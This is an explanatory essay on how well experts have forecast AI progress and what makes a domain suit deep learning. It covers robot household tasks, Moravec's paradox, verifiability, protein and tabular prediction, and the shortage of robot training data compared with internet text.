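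Holson had expected this to take about 15 months longer than it did, he writes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a follow-up with harder tasks such as separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. A camera near the gripper shows how the rubber fingers, the knife and the bread bend, and with enough demonstrations the model learns to press about as hard as it should. Holson's reasoning about which tasks needed force was sound, but he had not considered that a robot might judge force by sight.

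Winning a medal is also easier than doing useful work. An entrant needs only one good video, and Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% in its own trials. If each attempt succeeds 52% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97%, but the chance of succeeding in all seven daily attempts in a week is 0.52⁷, or about 1%. Some entries also made the original task easier. For example, the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had asked for someone to drop the keys into its hand.

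Holson revised his forecast with this difference in mind. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. The earlier figure assumed a long wait before a robot could do anything useful in a home, even as a demonstration, and that wait is over. Turning a demonstration into a product will still take time. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. He warns that a different table, other lighting or a new sock might cause current models to fail, and that each step towards generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data.

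When he wrote his follow-up, four items were still unclaimed: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool, and the key in one hand. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said that its robot had peeled the orange by hand and beaten Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the source for this claim, is a short news item that gives no success rates.

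### Which way the errors ran

Experts nearly always expected progress in language and mathematics to come later than it did. Machine-learning researchers, paid forecasters, superforecasters and economists all made this error, and it was largest for the hardest intellectual tasks. Forecasts for games were about right in the two cases covered here. In vision, the forecast for video was slightly too low and the one for adversarial images was slightly too high.

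Forecasts for physical tasks have erred in both directions. The 2016 researchers' forecasts for laundry folding and LEGO were too early, and car executives' forecasts for driving were much too early. Forecasts for robot running were probably too late, and so was Holson's for household demonstrations. Experts may have been too optimistic about robots until recently and may since have overcorrected. The errors may instead differ because the forecasts were about different kinds of success. Holson was predicting a first success on video, while the 2016 laundry milestone required a worker's speed and quality. The present evidence fits both explanations.

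The common claim that experts underrate language and overrate robots therefore rests on very few cases. If the direction of error in each of the two domains were a coin toss, this combination would occur one time in four. More language tests add little evidence, because the same few models produced most of the scores. The result also depends on which tasks were chosen, since the robotics forecasts of 2016 would have looked cautious on a list with more running tasks and fewer folding tasks.

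Forecasters did fairly well when a test already existed, scores on it were rising and they were predicting about a year ahead, as with FrontierMath in 2025. They did badly at predicting which domain would start to improve, and the people closest to the work were not reliably better. Nobody had measured robots on Holson's 15 tasks before, so he had no past scores to extrapolate from and had to reason from what he thought each task required.

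## What makes a domain suit deep learning?

Holson judged his 15 tasks by what he thought each one required. Other people have proposed similar rules for predicting which tasks, in general, machines will learn. It matters whether they proposed each rule before or after the successes it fits, because it is easy to find a pattern in known results.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about was difficult or impossible. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals have been seeing and moving for so long that natural selection has refined those skills until they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it feels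 hard only because people are not yet good at it.

Moravec's paradox began as a summary of what existing programs could do. It held as a forecast for about two decades. Then speech and object recognition, both forms of perception, became the first large domains where deep learning beat other methods, years before it could write an essay or solve a competition problem. Robotics fits the paradox better, since AI matched the best Putnam entrants before it could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Language could count for or against the paradox, because talking is effortless for nearly everyone but evolved recently.

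Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox and that it reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, so nobody writes papers about it. Predicting stock prices is hard for both, and few serious researchers try. The remaining tasks are easy for one group and hard for the other. Those tasks alone show a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if there is none among tasks as a whole. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012, and that the same could happen to robotics.

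His argument about selection is sound, but forecasters mostly care about the tasks that people can do and machines can't yet. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a version of the paradox for these tasks. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less. Evolution therefore can't have passed on the setting of each connection, only the brain's general design and its way of learning. It will have refined these most for skills that are old and important for survival. Machines should be slowest to match people at such skills, unless they can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime.

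Erdil suggests that skills with a wide gap between typical and excellent performers should be automated sooner. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, whereas the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, so mathematics should be automated before walking. In December 2024 he predicted that mathematics, software, digital art and parts of management would be automated early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. Software and mathematics have since gone as he expected, and no robot does a plumber's job. He made these predictions before the outcomes were known, although language models were already improving quickly at mathematics and code.

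Neither version explains why deep learning succeeded at object recognition before language, since eyesight is about as old and as valuable for survival as any human skill. Erdil's exception for large amounts of data could cover this case, but then data is the main explanation and the evolutionary part adds little.

### Rules from 2016 and 2017

Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at Baidu, gave business executives a rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016): if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He was generalising from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a response, and he warned that it needs a lot of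 data.

The rule came after the successes in speech and images, so only language and robotics tested it. It was a poor guide for language, where a school essay takes a person an hour or more and Putnam contestants have an average of half an hour for each problem. Ng never claimed that slower tasks were out of reach, but the rule is of little use for distinguishing tasks unless slower ones are harder. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the article's table of AI abilities left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. These were the abilities people cared about most nine years later. Applying the rule to each word a language model writes, which would take a person less than a second, would make it fit language, but it would then exclude nothing, because any long task consists of short steps.

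Ng's rule overestimates what can be automated in robotics. People tighten their grip on a slipping glass without thinking, but this is still difficult for robots. Ng may have meant to exclude movement when he wrote of "mental" tasks, in which case his rule doesn't apply to robotics.

A year later, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell drew up a more careful list in *What can machine learning do?* (2017). They condensed a 21-item questionnaire into eight criteria and limited their claims to the methods dominant at the time. The table compares the criteria with what has happened since; the second column is a judgement.

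| A task suits machine learning if | How the criterion has held up by 2026 |
|---|---|
| it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Too narrow, since chatbots accept almost any request |
| large digital sets of input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them | Well |
| it has clear feedback, goals and measures | Well |
| it needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | Badly |
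| nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Unclear, since models now give explanations that may not match how they reached the answer |
| it tolerates errors | Well |
| the thing to be learned does not change quickly | Well |
| it needs no dexterity or mobility | Well for handling objects, less well for walking and running |

The criterion about long reasoning failed for the same reason as Ng's rule, though Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had already made an exception for chess and Go. A computer can simulate those games perfectly and so produce millions of its own training examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also expected machines to take over some creative work, where a program could tell better results from worse ones. Four years earlier, Frey and Osborne had put creative work among the occupations safest from automation.

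Few people recognised in 2017 that language met the criterion for labelled data, because plain text supplies labelled pairs only when the task is to predict the next word. So whether a domain meets a criterion can depend on how researchers define the task.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell blamed robots' clumsiness on their mechanical hands and arms, and much less on machine learning. Evidence since then points mostly the other way. When a person records a demonstration by steering a robot remotely through a task, the hardware is evidently good enough for that task. Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Holson's tasks with simple grippers, while a model with no earlier robot training failed at all of them. Better hands would surely help with some jobs, but the lack of them was not what had kept robots from doing these tasks.

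A later rule extended Ng's limit from one second to a few minutes. *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) observes that AI had mastered tasks that a qualified person could do in a single pass without knowing the particular situation. It compares these successes to a tennis player's titles at several tournaments, which are no reason to expect a win in the Tour de France. The rule was a fair description of AI in 2023, but it soon stopped being a useful limit, since language models now work for hours on software and test and revise their own code.

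### Answers that are cheap to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, who has worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Checking a finished sudoku takes a moment, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Checking works best when people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked from worse to better. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets these conditions.

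Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar proposal in *Verifiability* that November. He writes that the best clue to whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the steps, and that the best clue now is whether somebody can verify the result. A model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. On tasks that don't meet these conditions, models have to improve through generalisation or imitation, which he considers weaker.

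Both proposals rely on reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. By 2025 this procedure had greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, so both men were partly explaining known results. DeepSeek's score on the Putnam paper and the new theorems of 2026 came after Wei's essay, and so far such later results have supported both proposals.

Automatic checking fits the earlier successes less well. A program can score speech and image recognition, but only where people have supplied the right answers. GPT-3 learned to write by imitation, which Karpathy ranks as a weaker method, even though no program could reliably tell whether an essay was good. Automatic checking explains why mathematics and code advanced so quickly after 2024, but not how models became fluent.

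Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. He also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. His evidence therefore has the same weakness as the evidence for Moravec's paradox, because tasks that would count against the law are rarely in the sample. The law also covers only solvable tasks, so its defenders can always explain a failure by calling the task impossible.

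In 2023, *Toward Better AI Milestones* looked for achievements that would be both easy to judge and meaningful. Only two candidates seemed to meet every requirement: a top result on the Putnam, and doing the laundry in a house that the robot had never seen. AI has since managed the Putnam but not the laundry, even though anyone can judge whether clothes are clean and folded.

A model can practise mathematics more easily than folding a shirt. A program can restart a mathematics problem instantly and run thousands of attempts in parallel, whereas somebody has to crumple the shirt again before each attempt. Wei argues that progress is faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster. This may also help to explain why running robots, but not laundry robots, beat the 2016 forecast. Engineers can easily let a simulated robot fall over millions of times, and a hard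 floor is easier to simulate than a crumpled shirt.

### Five properties

The parts of these rules that have held up come down to five properties of a domain.

The most important requirement is a stock of recorded examples that contain both the input and the correct output. Speech researchers had recordings with transcripts, and ImageNet had photographs with labels. A video of someone tying a shoelace doesn't record the correct output for a robot, which is the forces and joint movements it would need to produce. Lambert (2023) notes in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that researchers can collect text from the web but usually have to create robot data themselves.

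An automatic score is one that a program can give an output without a person. Researchers can sometimes create one, such as by writing an answer key for mathematics problems or tests for a piece of software. But the score may measure a stand-in for the real task. For example, GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 while still lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs.

Being able to run many trials quickly matters when each action changes what happens next, as in a game, a computer program or a robot's grasp. A robot that made one attempt per minute, day and night, would need nearly two years to make a million attempts. Trials matter much less for transcribing speech, because the output doesn't change the recording and a model can train on the same recordings repeatedly.

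A domain's tolerance for errors affects whether a model is useful there more than whether the model can learn. Dictation software that gets one word in twenty wrong is useful to someone who can correct the text. The average harm per attempt is the error rate multiplied by the average harm from each error, so a domain where errors are very harmful needs a much lower error rate.

Finally, the cases a model is used on should resemble its training data. Some change is tolerable if new data arrive quickly enough. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell give the example of spam filters, which keep working even though spammers change their methods, because new emails arrive faster than the spam changes.

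The table rates eight domains on these properties, roughly and with hindsight. "Not needed" means that training on recorded examples is enough.

| Domain | Recorded examples | Automatic score | Cheap trials | Tolerates errors | Future like training data | Result of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Mostly | Replaced older methods from 2011 |
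| Naming objects in photographs | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Mostly | Replaced older methods from 2012 |
| Writing and translation | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Mostly | Mostly | Succeeded in steps from 2014 |
| Competition mathematics | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Matched the best people by 2025 |
| Protein structure | Partly | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Mostly | Succeeded in 2020 |
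| Tables of data | Usually | Yes | Not needed | Varies | Varies | Behind decision trees until about 2025 |
| Life outcomes | Few | Yes | Not needed | Varies | Partly | Barely better than simple methods in 2020 |
| Handling objects with a robot | Few | Partly | No | Often not | Partly | Good demonstrations, low reliability |

Handling objects ranks last, as it should, but anyone who chooses the properties after seeing the results can get that result. Eight domains are also too few to show how much each property matters. The entries for proteins, tables and life outcomes are a better test, because the rules above were drawn mainly from other cases.

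### Proteins, life outcomes and tables

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 scored a median of about 92 out of 100. The organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement.

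AlphaFold had a modest amount of training data. The public archive held about 170,000 known protein structures, many of which had taken months or years of laboratory work, while ImageNet's contest set alone had more than a million labelled images. AlphaFold partly made up for this by using related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain touch, a mutation at one often comes with a matching mutation at the other, so comparing many related sequences gives clues to the shape. AlphaFold did worse on proteins with few known relatives. Its designers also built facts about geometry into the network. How many examples a domain needs therefore depends on how much information each input contains and how much the designers already know about the problem.

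Life outcomes are the opposite case. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Each of the 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected from birth to age nine, and predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The score was

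R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

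This domain had an automatic score, and the test families came from the same study as the training families. One possible reason for the poor results is that there were only about 2,100 training families, far fewer than the number of variables. Another is that the data lacked the information needed to predict the outcomes. Two families with identical records at age nine can have very different lives by age 15, because one parent falls ill or a teacher takes an interest in one child. If nothing in the records is related to such differences, no method can predict them, however many families it trains on.

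We can't tell from the challenge how much each reason contributed. Still, the list needs a sixth property, that the input contains enough information to determine the output. Speech, photographs and proteins clearly have it. People can understand recorded speech and name the objects in photographs, and most proteins fold into much the same shape every time. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell included this property in their criterion about data, where it is easy to overlook.

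Tables of data, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, meet most of the criteria on the list, but neural networks did poorly on them for years. Methods based on decision trees usually did better. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, such as whether a customer's income is above a certain amount. Boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared tree-based methods with neural networks in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). On 45 datasets with up to about 10,000 training rows, the tree-based methods performed better even after long tuning of both.

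They traced the gap to several features of tables. Outcomes often change abruptly at a threshold, which trees capture easily and networks tend to smooth over. Tables also contain many useless columns, which trees can ignore but which make a network less accurate. Each column also has its own meaning, but a standard network starts by mixing them all together. In a photograph, by contrast, every pixel is the same kind of thing, which a convolutional network exploits. The properties in the table above indicate whether a machine can learn a task from data, but not whether deep learning will do it better than another method.

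Pretraining has since made deep learning work well on small tables. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in January 2025, learns a general method for making predictions from tables. This matters because knowledge from one table had seemed useless for another, since a hospital's columns, for example, have nothing in common with a bank's. The team generated millions of artificial tables from randomly chosen chains of cause and effect, hid some of the values and trained a transformer to fill them in. Given a labelled table and some new rows, the model predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights, much as GPT-3 works from examples in its input. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in a few seconds than the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

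By 2026 the lead had extended to larger tables. The usual benchmark is TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the newest TabPFN model beats every other single model there on tables of up to 100,000 rows, and that a slower version beats AutoGluon, an automatic system that combines many models and takes four hours to tune. These are the developers' own results, but work on rival designs gives a similar picture. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) treats an earlier TabPFN and a competitor, TabICLv2, as the state of the art among pretrained models. It still includes CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, as a strong comparison because CatBoost works well without tuning.

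Small differences between the leading models mean little. *FTFM* (2026), which presents another such model, finds that rankings depend on whether each model makes one prediction or averages several. A larger uncertainty is how well the models perform when the data changes. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that all 51 TabArena tasks assume the test rows come from the same distribution as the training rows. A bank predicting next year's defaults from last year's loans can't count on this, so a model that ranks high on TabArena may not predict those defaults well.

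A learning method needs assumptions that suit its domain. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 proves this by showing that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible relationship between inputs and outputs. Suppose that each case has ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and that the training data cover 24 of them. The answers to the other 1,000 could form any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and for each case exactly half of these patterns have "yes" as the answer. If every pattern is equally likely, no method can do better than a coin toss. But almost all of these patterns are random noise, whereas real domains have structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, for example, and related proteins have similar shapes. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a general answer about which domains will suit which method, but it doesn't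 identify the real domains that suit the assumptions built into neural networks either. For tabular data, researchers found out only by comparing methods, and the answer changed within three years.

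## Why is there no robot equivalent of internet text?

Handling objects came last among the eight domains partly because so few examples of it have been recorded, and robot developers have to make nearly every example themselves. Text is at the other extreme, with about 300 trillion tokens of good text accessible, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate cited by Construction Physics. That is a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on.

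### What a robot training example contains

Take one moment from a recording in which a robot arm folds a towel. The input is the camera images, an instruction such as "fold the towel", and the robot's state, meaning the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. The correct output is what the robot did next, usually a short run of joint angles or hand positions. The model predicts these numbers, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and the recording, often measured as

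error = (1/n) Σ (âⱼ − aⱼ)²,

where the aⱼ are the n recorded numbers and the âⱼ are the predicted ones. At 30 steps a second, an hour of recording holds 108,000 such moments.

Learning from a recording that includes the robot's actions is much like predicting the next word, because the recording already contains the right answers. But only a robot, or a device built to resemble one, produces such a recording. A video of a person folding a towel contains no forces or motor commands, and the movements of a five-fingered hand don't translate exactly to a two-fingered gripper. Somebody has to work out what the robot should have done at each moment, which is what the model was supposed to learn.

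### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large image-and-text model. The largest set of remotely steered robot recordings that he knew of contained about one year of data, which a fleet of robots and operators had collected in less than a year. He calculated that collecting a robot dataset as large as the image-and-text model's would take 100,000 years at that rate.

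The editorial gives no reading speed and relies on a conversion that Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence posted online, but the calculation can be roughly reconstructed. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so that is some 17 trillion tokens. Construction Physics puts the training data of the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is reasonable even without counting the pictures.

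The reading time depends heavily on the choice of model, though. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take the same reader only about 1,700 years, and it could already translate and answer questions. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, from the robotics newsletter It Can Think, sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, or about 11,000 years of reading.

Robot datasets have grown faster. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first general model, according to It Can Think. That is just over a year of continuous recording, which matches Goldberg's figure of one year. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes more than 100,000 hours. The American start-up Generalist AI claimed 270,000 hours in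 *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, and over 500,000 the following April. The table converts these and other figures into years of continuous recording.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, open to anyone | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence, for its first general model | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | over 100,000 | 11 |
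| Ambi Robotics, parcel sorting | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist, November 2025 (company claim) | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 (company claim) | over 500,000 | 57 |
| YouTube, without motor commands (Goldberg's figure) | about 300 million | 35,000 |
| Text and pictures for a large model (Goldberg's figure) | about 900 million | 100,000 |

Generalist's two claims are consistent, since it also reported in November that it was collecting 10,000 new hours a week. At that pace, one company would need about 1,700 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. If its total doubled every year instead, it would need eleven. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show that the 100,000-year wait came from assuming a constant rate of collection. Goldberg still made the argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

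Goldberg could fairly object to counting the newest datasets, because he was asking for video paired with a robot's own motion commands, and the Xiaomi and Generalist data come mainly from people wearing or holding devices. By his standard, the largest robot dataset in the table is from Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels.

### Hours of reading and hours of handling

A larger problem is that the comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects as the same amount of data. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens. An hour from a robot with two cameras at 30 frames a second contains 216,000 pictures, nearly all almost identical to the one before. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on fast physical skills, cites estimates that people's senses take in about a billion bits a second, of which they consciously perceive about ten. An hour of handling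 objects contains vastly more data than an hour of reading if all the sensory input matters, but it may contain less if only the consciously perceived part does.

Token counts are a poor measure of how much robot data there is, because the number of tokens in a movement depends on how engineers encode it. Suppose a recording describes one robot hand with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, 30 times a second. A common method turns every number into a token, which makes 240 tokens for 1.33 seconds of movement. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, keeps only the points where the path bends and describes the same 1.33 seconds with at most ten tokens. The first dataset looks at least 24 times larger, although both record the same movement.

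Some hours of robot data are also more useful than others. Ambi's machines have recorded 22 years of parcel sorting, but those recordings contain little information about how to peel an orange. Generalist reports that, in its own comparisons, the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the volume. Internet text is varied because billions of people wrote it about whatever concerned them, whereas a company that hires people to handle objects has to create that variety deliberately.

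Nobody knows how much robot data would be enough. A five-year-old, who can pick up almost anything, has been awake for perhaps 20,000 hours, a fifth of what Xiaomi collected. But the child has heard only about 50 million words, and GPT-3 needed around 4,500 times as many to write well. If robots needed the same multiple of a child's experience, they would need about 90 million hours of data, or 10,000 years. We have no good reason to expect the same multiple, and the child's brain starts with whatever evolution has provided. Goldberg's number is best understood as the size of one dataset that worked for language, not as a measurement of what robots need.

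### Where robot data can come from

Teleoperation gives the most closely matched data because it records the same kind of robot that will do the task. But it is slow and expensive. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a robot's and an operator's time, and apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful, according to Construction Physics. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, so they work slowly and clumsily, and the model copies this. Recording in varied settings adds to the expense. To record in real homes and other everyday places, the DROID project used 50 collectors on three continents, and one researcher spent much of his time driving robots around in rented vans, according to Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

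With a handheld gripper, people can record training data without a robot. The usual design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a robot-style gripper that a person holds and squeezes while a camera films the work. The recording contains the gripper's position and how far it was open, which are close to what a robot needs. The remaining cost is mostly wages and a cheap device, which a collector can carry into kitchens, offices and factories. Labelling used to be another large cost because people had to describe each clip. Xiaomi used an image-and-text model to describe more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks.

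This data comes from people rather than robots, so it has no joint angles and can include movements that a robot arm can't make, such as some ways of reaching around a shelf. Xiaomi therefore trained its model further on about 10,000 hours of other recordings, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. Generalist claims to need much less. It says that the initial training of GEN-1, its April 2026 model, used no robot data, and that about one hour of robot recordings was then enough for each task it demonstrated.

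Film from head-mounted cameras is even cheaper, since people can wear one while doing their ordinary work. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean any flat in New York for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Such film shows the hands and objects from roughly the right angle, but it does not record forces, and software has to estimate the fingers' three-dimensional positions from flat images. Goldberg considers this estimate too inaccurate for robot learning and does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. If he is right, YouTube's 35,000 years of video will not make up for the shortage of robot data either.

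Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models become able to use human video for robot tasks as they get larger. The company was testing its own models, but the result would matter a great deal if others confirmed it, because video is by far the largest stock of data. Karl Pertsch, who helped to organise two of the main open robot datasets, told Davison that human data will help but robots will still need much data of their own for fine control. One alternative is to attach more sensors to the person. Daniela Rus's group at MIT records fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze while volunteers cook, which captures some of what a camera misses but loses much of video's cost advantage.

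Robots already at work could eventually supply more data than any of these, and customers would pay for it. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million parcels in four years. But robots that do useful work mostly repeat one task, such as welding the same joint, and their owners save little of the data. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics start-up Skild, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody will deploy a robot until it is useful, and making it useful takes data. Physical Intelligence is trying to start a cycle of deployment and data collection at a chocolate factory near its offices.

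### Why simulation has worked for legs

Simulation involves no wages or repairs, and a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. Figure taught its humanoid to walk this way, fitting years of simulated practice into a few hours, and the result worked on the real robot. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the legs in half. Nearly every humanoid maker now teaches walking in simulation.

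Hands are harder partly because of friction. Suppose that two rubber fingers hold a glass of weight W, each pressing with force N. Friction can hold up at most μN at each finger, where μ describes how well rubber grips glass, so the glass stays up only if

2μN ≥ W.

In a simulator with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5, each finger must press with 3 newtons to hold a glass that weighs 3 newtons, or about 300 grams. If the real glass is wet and μ is 0.25, each finger must press with 6 newtons. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 4 newtons would drop it. Friction matters for walking robots too, but the robot's weight presses its foot onto the floor, the floor keeps its shape, and the robot can correct a small slip at the next step.

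Engineers usually deal with this by varying the unknown quantities at random during training, which they call domain randomisation. A robot that has practised with μ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 will learn to press with at least 7.5 newtons, which also works for the wet glass. But that grip, though safe for hard objects, might crush a paper cup. The simulator would also have to calculate how the cup bends, and cloth and food are even harder to simulate.

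Reinforcement learning has a second difficulty with hands, because a robot moving at random will never complete most tasks. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to hammer in a nail. When the score depended only on whether the nail went in, the model never learned. With extra points for steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and had better technique. For walking, a program can easily award partial points at every moment, for example for staying upright or moving forwards.

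Simulation has had some success in teaching robots to handle objects. OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but it took the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, under a constantly widening range of conditions, to master one rigid object. More recently, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 environments. A real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate and do several similar tasks. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and fitting one part into another because they did not think current simulators were accurate enough. They hope to extend the method as simulators improve, and Pathak thinks enough variety will close the gap. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less hopeful.

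### Why one robot's data may not suit another

Text used to train one language model works just as well for the next, but robot recordings depend on the body that made them. For example, if an arm has two 30-centimetre sections and its elbow is bent at a right angle, its hand is about 42 centimetres from its shoulder. With the same joint angles, an arm with 35-centimetre sections puts its hand about 49 centimetres away. That 7-centimetre difference is enough to miss a cup.

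Engineers can avoid this problem by recording the movement of the hand instead of the joints, as Xiaomi and Astribot do, and letting each robot's software work out its own joint angles. But the same hand movement can have different effects on different robots. In their survey *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that a different gripper or a mobile base changes how a robot touches an object and how it recovers from a mistake. For example, a hand with three fingers grasps a cup differently from a hand with two, even when the goal is still to lift it.

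Some knowledge does carry over between robots. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment, at a time when the largest datasets used in research held a few tens of hours. A robot whose own data contained no Coke can was able to pick one up after training on data from robots that had handled them. It could already pick things up and needed to learn only what to reach for. Domae and colleagues see this as an example of a general pattern in which goals and the appearance of objects are easy to share between robots but leave much of the movement to be worked out, while recorded actions are more directly useful but more closely tied to one body. A thousand hours of data from another robot may therefore be worth much less than a thousand hours from one's own, and there is no established way to calculate how much less.

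### Does more data produce better robots?

If robots followed a scaling law like the one for text, developers could at least estimate how much data they need. Generalist was the first to claim such a law for large amounts of real-world data on handling objects. It trained copies of its GEN-0 model on different parts of its 270,000 hours of data, then fine-tuned each copy on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. The error in predicting the next action fell as a power law of the number of recorded movements in the initial training, with constants fitted for each set of tasks. Models with one billion weights stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion kept improving.

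A lower prediction error doesn't always mean more completed tasks. Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup, and half of the demonstrators went 1 unit to the left and half went 1 unit to the right. A model that always goes right has errors of 0 and 2, so its average squared error is (0² + 2²)/2 = 2. A model that goes straight ahead is always off by 1, so its average squared error is only 1, but it knocks over the cup every time. Generalist tracks a second measure that penalises this kind of compromise, and found that models with low values on both measures did best after fine-tuning.

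The direct check is to count completed tasks on real robots. In Generalist's own tests of this kind, the judges did not know which model they were watching, and more initial training data gave higher success rates. The company reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1 on tasks it chose, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without any initial training. It changed both the training method and the amount of data between GEN-0 and GEN-1, so the rise from 64% to 99% doesn't isolate the effect of data.

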